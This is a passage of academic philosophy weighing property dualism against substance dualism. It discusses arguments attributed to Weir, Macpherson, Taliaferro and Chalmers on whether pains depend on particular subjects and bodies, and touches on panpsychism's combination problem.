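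He could still ask why your pain depends on your body when another pain just like it depends on no body. Property dualists dislike unexplained necessities, and this looks like one. But particular things often depend in this way on whatever has them. The dent in a car door could not have existed without that door, although another door could have had a dent of exactly the same shape. A property dualist can say that your pain depends on you, and a ghost's pain on the ghost, because a pain is always a particular subject's pain. Lowe used almost the same idea against Hume, and it does not imply that the subject is immaterial.

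Even if Weir's argument succeeded, it would not establish that souls of the traditional kind exist. Cucu reports that Weir claims only that there is at least one non-physical substance for each individual, and does not claim to have shown that this substance is the self. Cucu thinks Weir concedes too much to Hume here, because a pain without a subject makes no more sense than a color without a surface.

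### One thing with two kinds of property

The property dualist's best defense is that a person is a single thing with both mental and physical properties. In *Property Dualism and the Merits of Solutions to the Mind-Body Problem*, Macpherson attributes a position of this sort to Galen Strawson, although Strawson calls himself a physicalist, and finds much the same view in Locke. She describes it as property dualism combined with substance monism, the view that there is only one kind of substance. This defense answers Schneider's argument because the single thing does not have to be wholly physical, and Weir's because there is no separate object made of experiences.

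Supporters of the defense have to give up the claim that everything in the world is an ordinary physical thing with a few unusual properties, because a thing with fundamental experiences is not ordinary in that sense. They also need either a physical object with exact boundaries or a basic law that allows for inexact ones. Finally, they must hold that a particular person's pains could not have existed without that person's body. Reflection on the nature of pain does not support this claim, so they have to defend it in some other way.

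They also lose much of the contrast with substance dualism. Spackman describes Charles Taliaferro's "integrative dualism", on which a mental substance has the material properties of its body while embodied. During life, Taliaferro's person and the property dualist's person could have exactly the same mental and physical properties, but Taliaferro's person could go on existing after losing all the physical ones.

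Chalmers, who did much to make property dualism respectable, used the term in a way that left open whether there are non-physical substances. According to the encyclopedia, he had expressed a preference for substance dualism by 2016. *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* (Chalmers 2013) defines dualism without mentioning substances, as the thesis that not all truths about consciousness hold in virtue of the truths of physics. Weir credits Chalmers with suggesting that the serious alternatives to physicalism are forms of panpsychism and substance dualism.

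Chalmers's discussion of the combination problem shows one attraction of substance dualism. A panpsychist has to explain how the tiny subjects in a brain could add up to one human subject, while a dualist may treat human subjects as basic, along with their experiences. A dualist who does this accepts a non-physical substance, in the sense of a unified thing that persists through change, but may still deny, as Nida-Rümelin does, that such a subject could exist without a brain.
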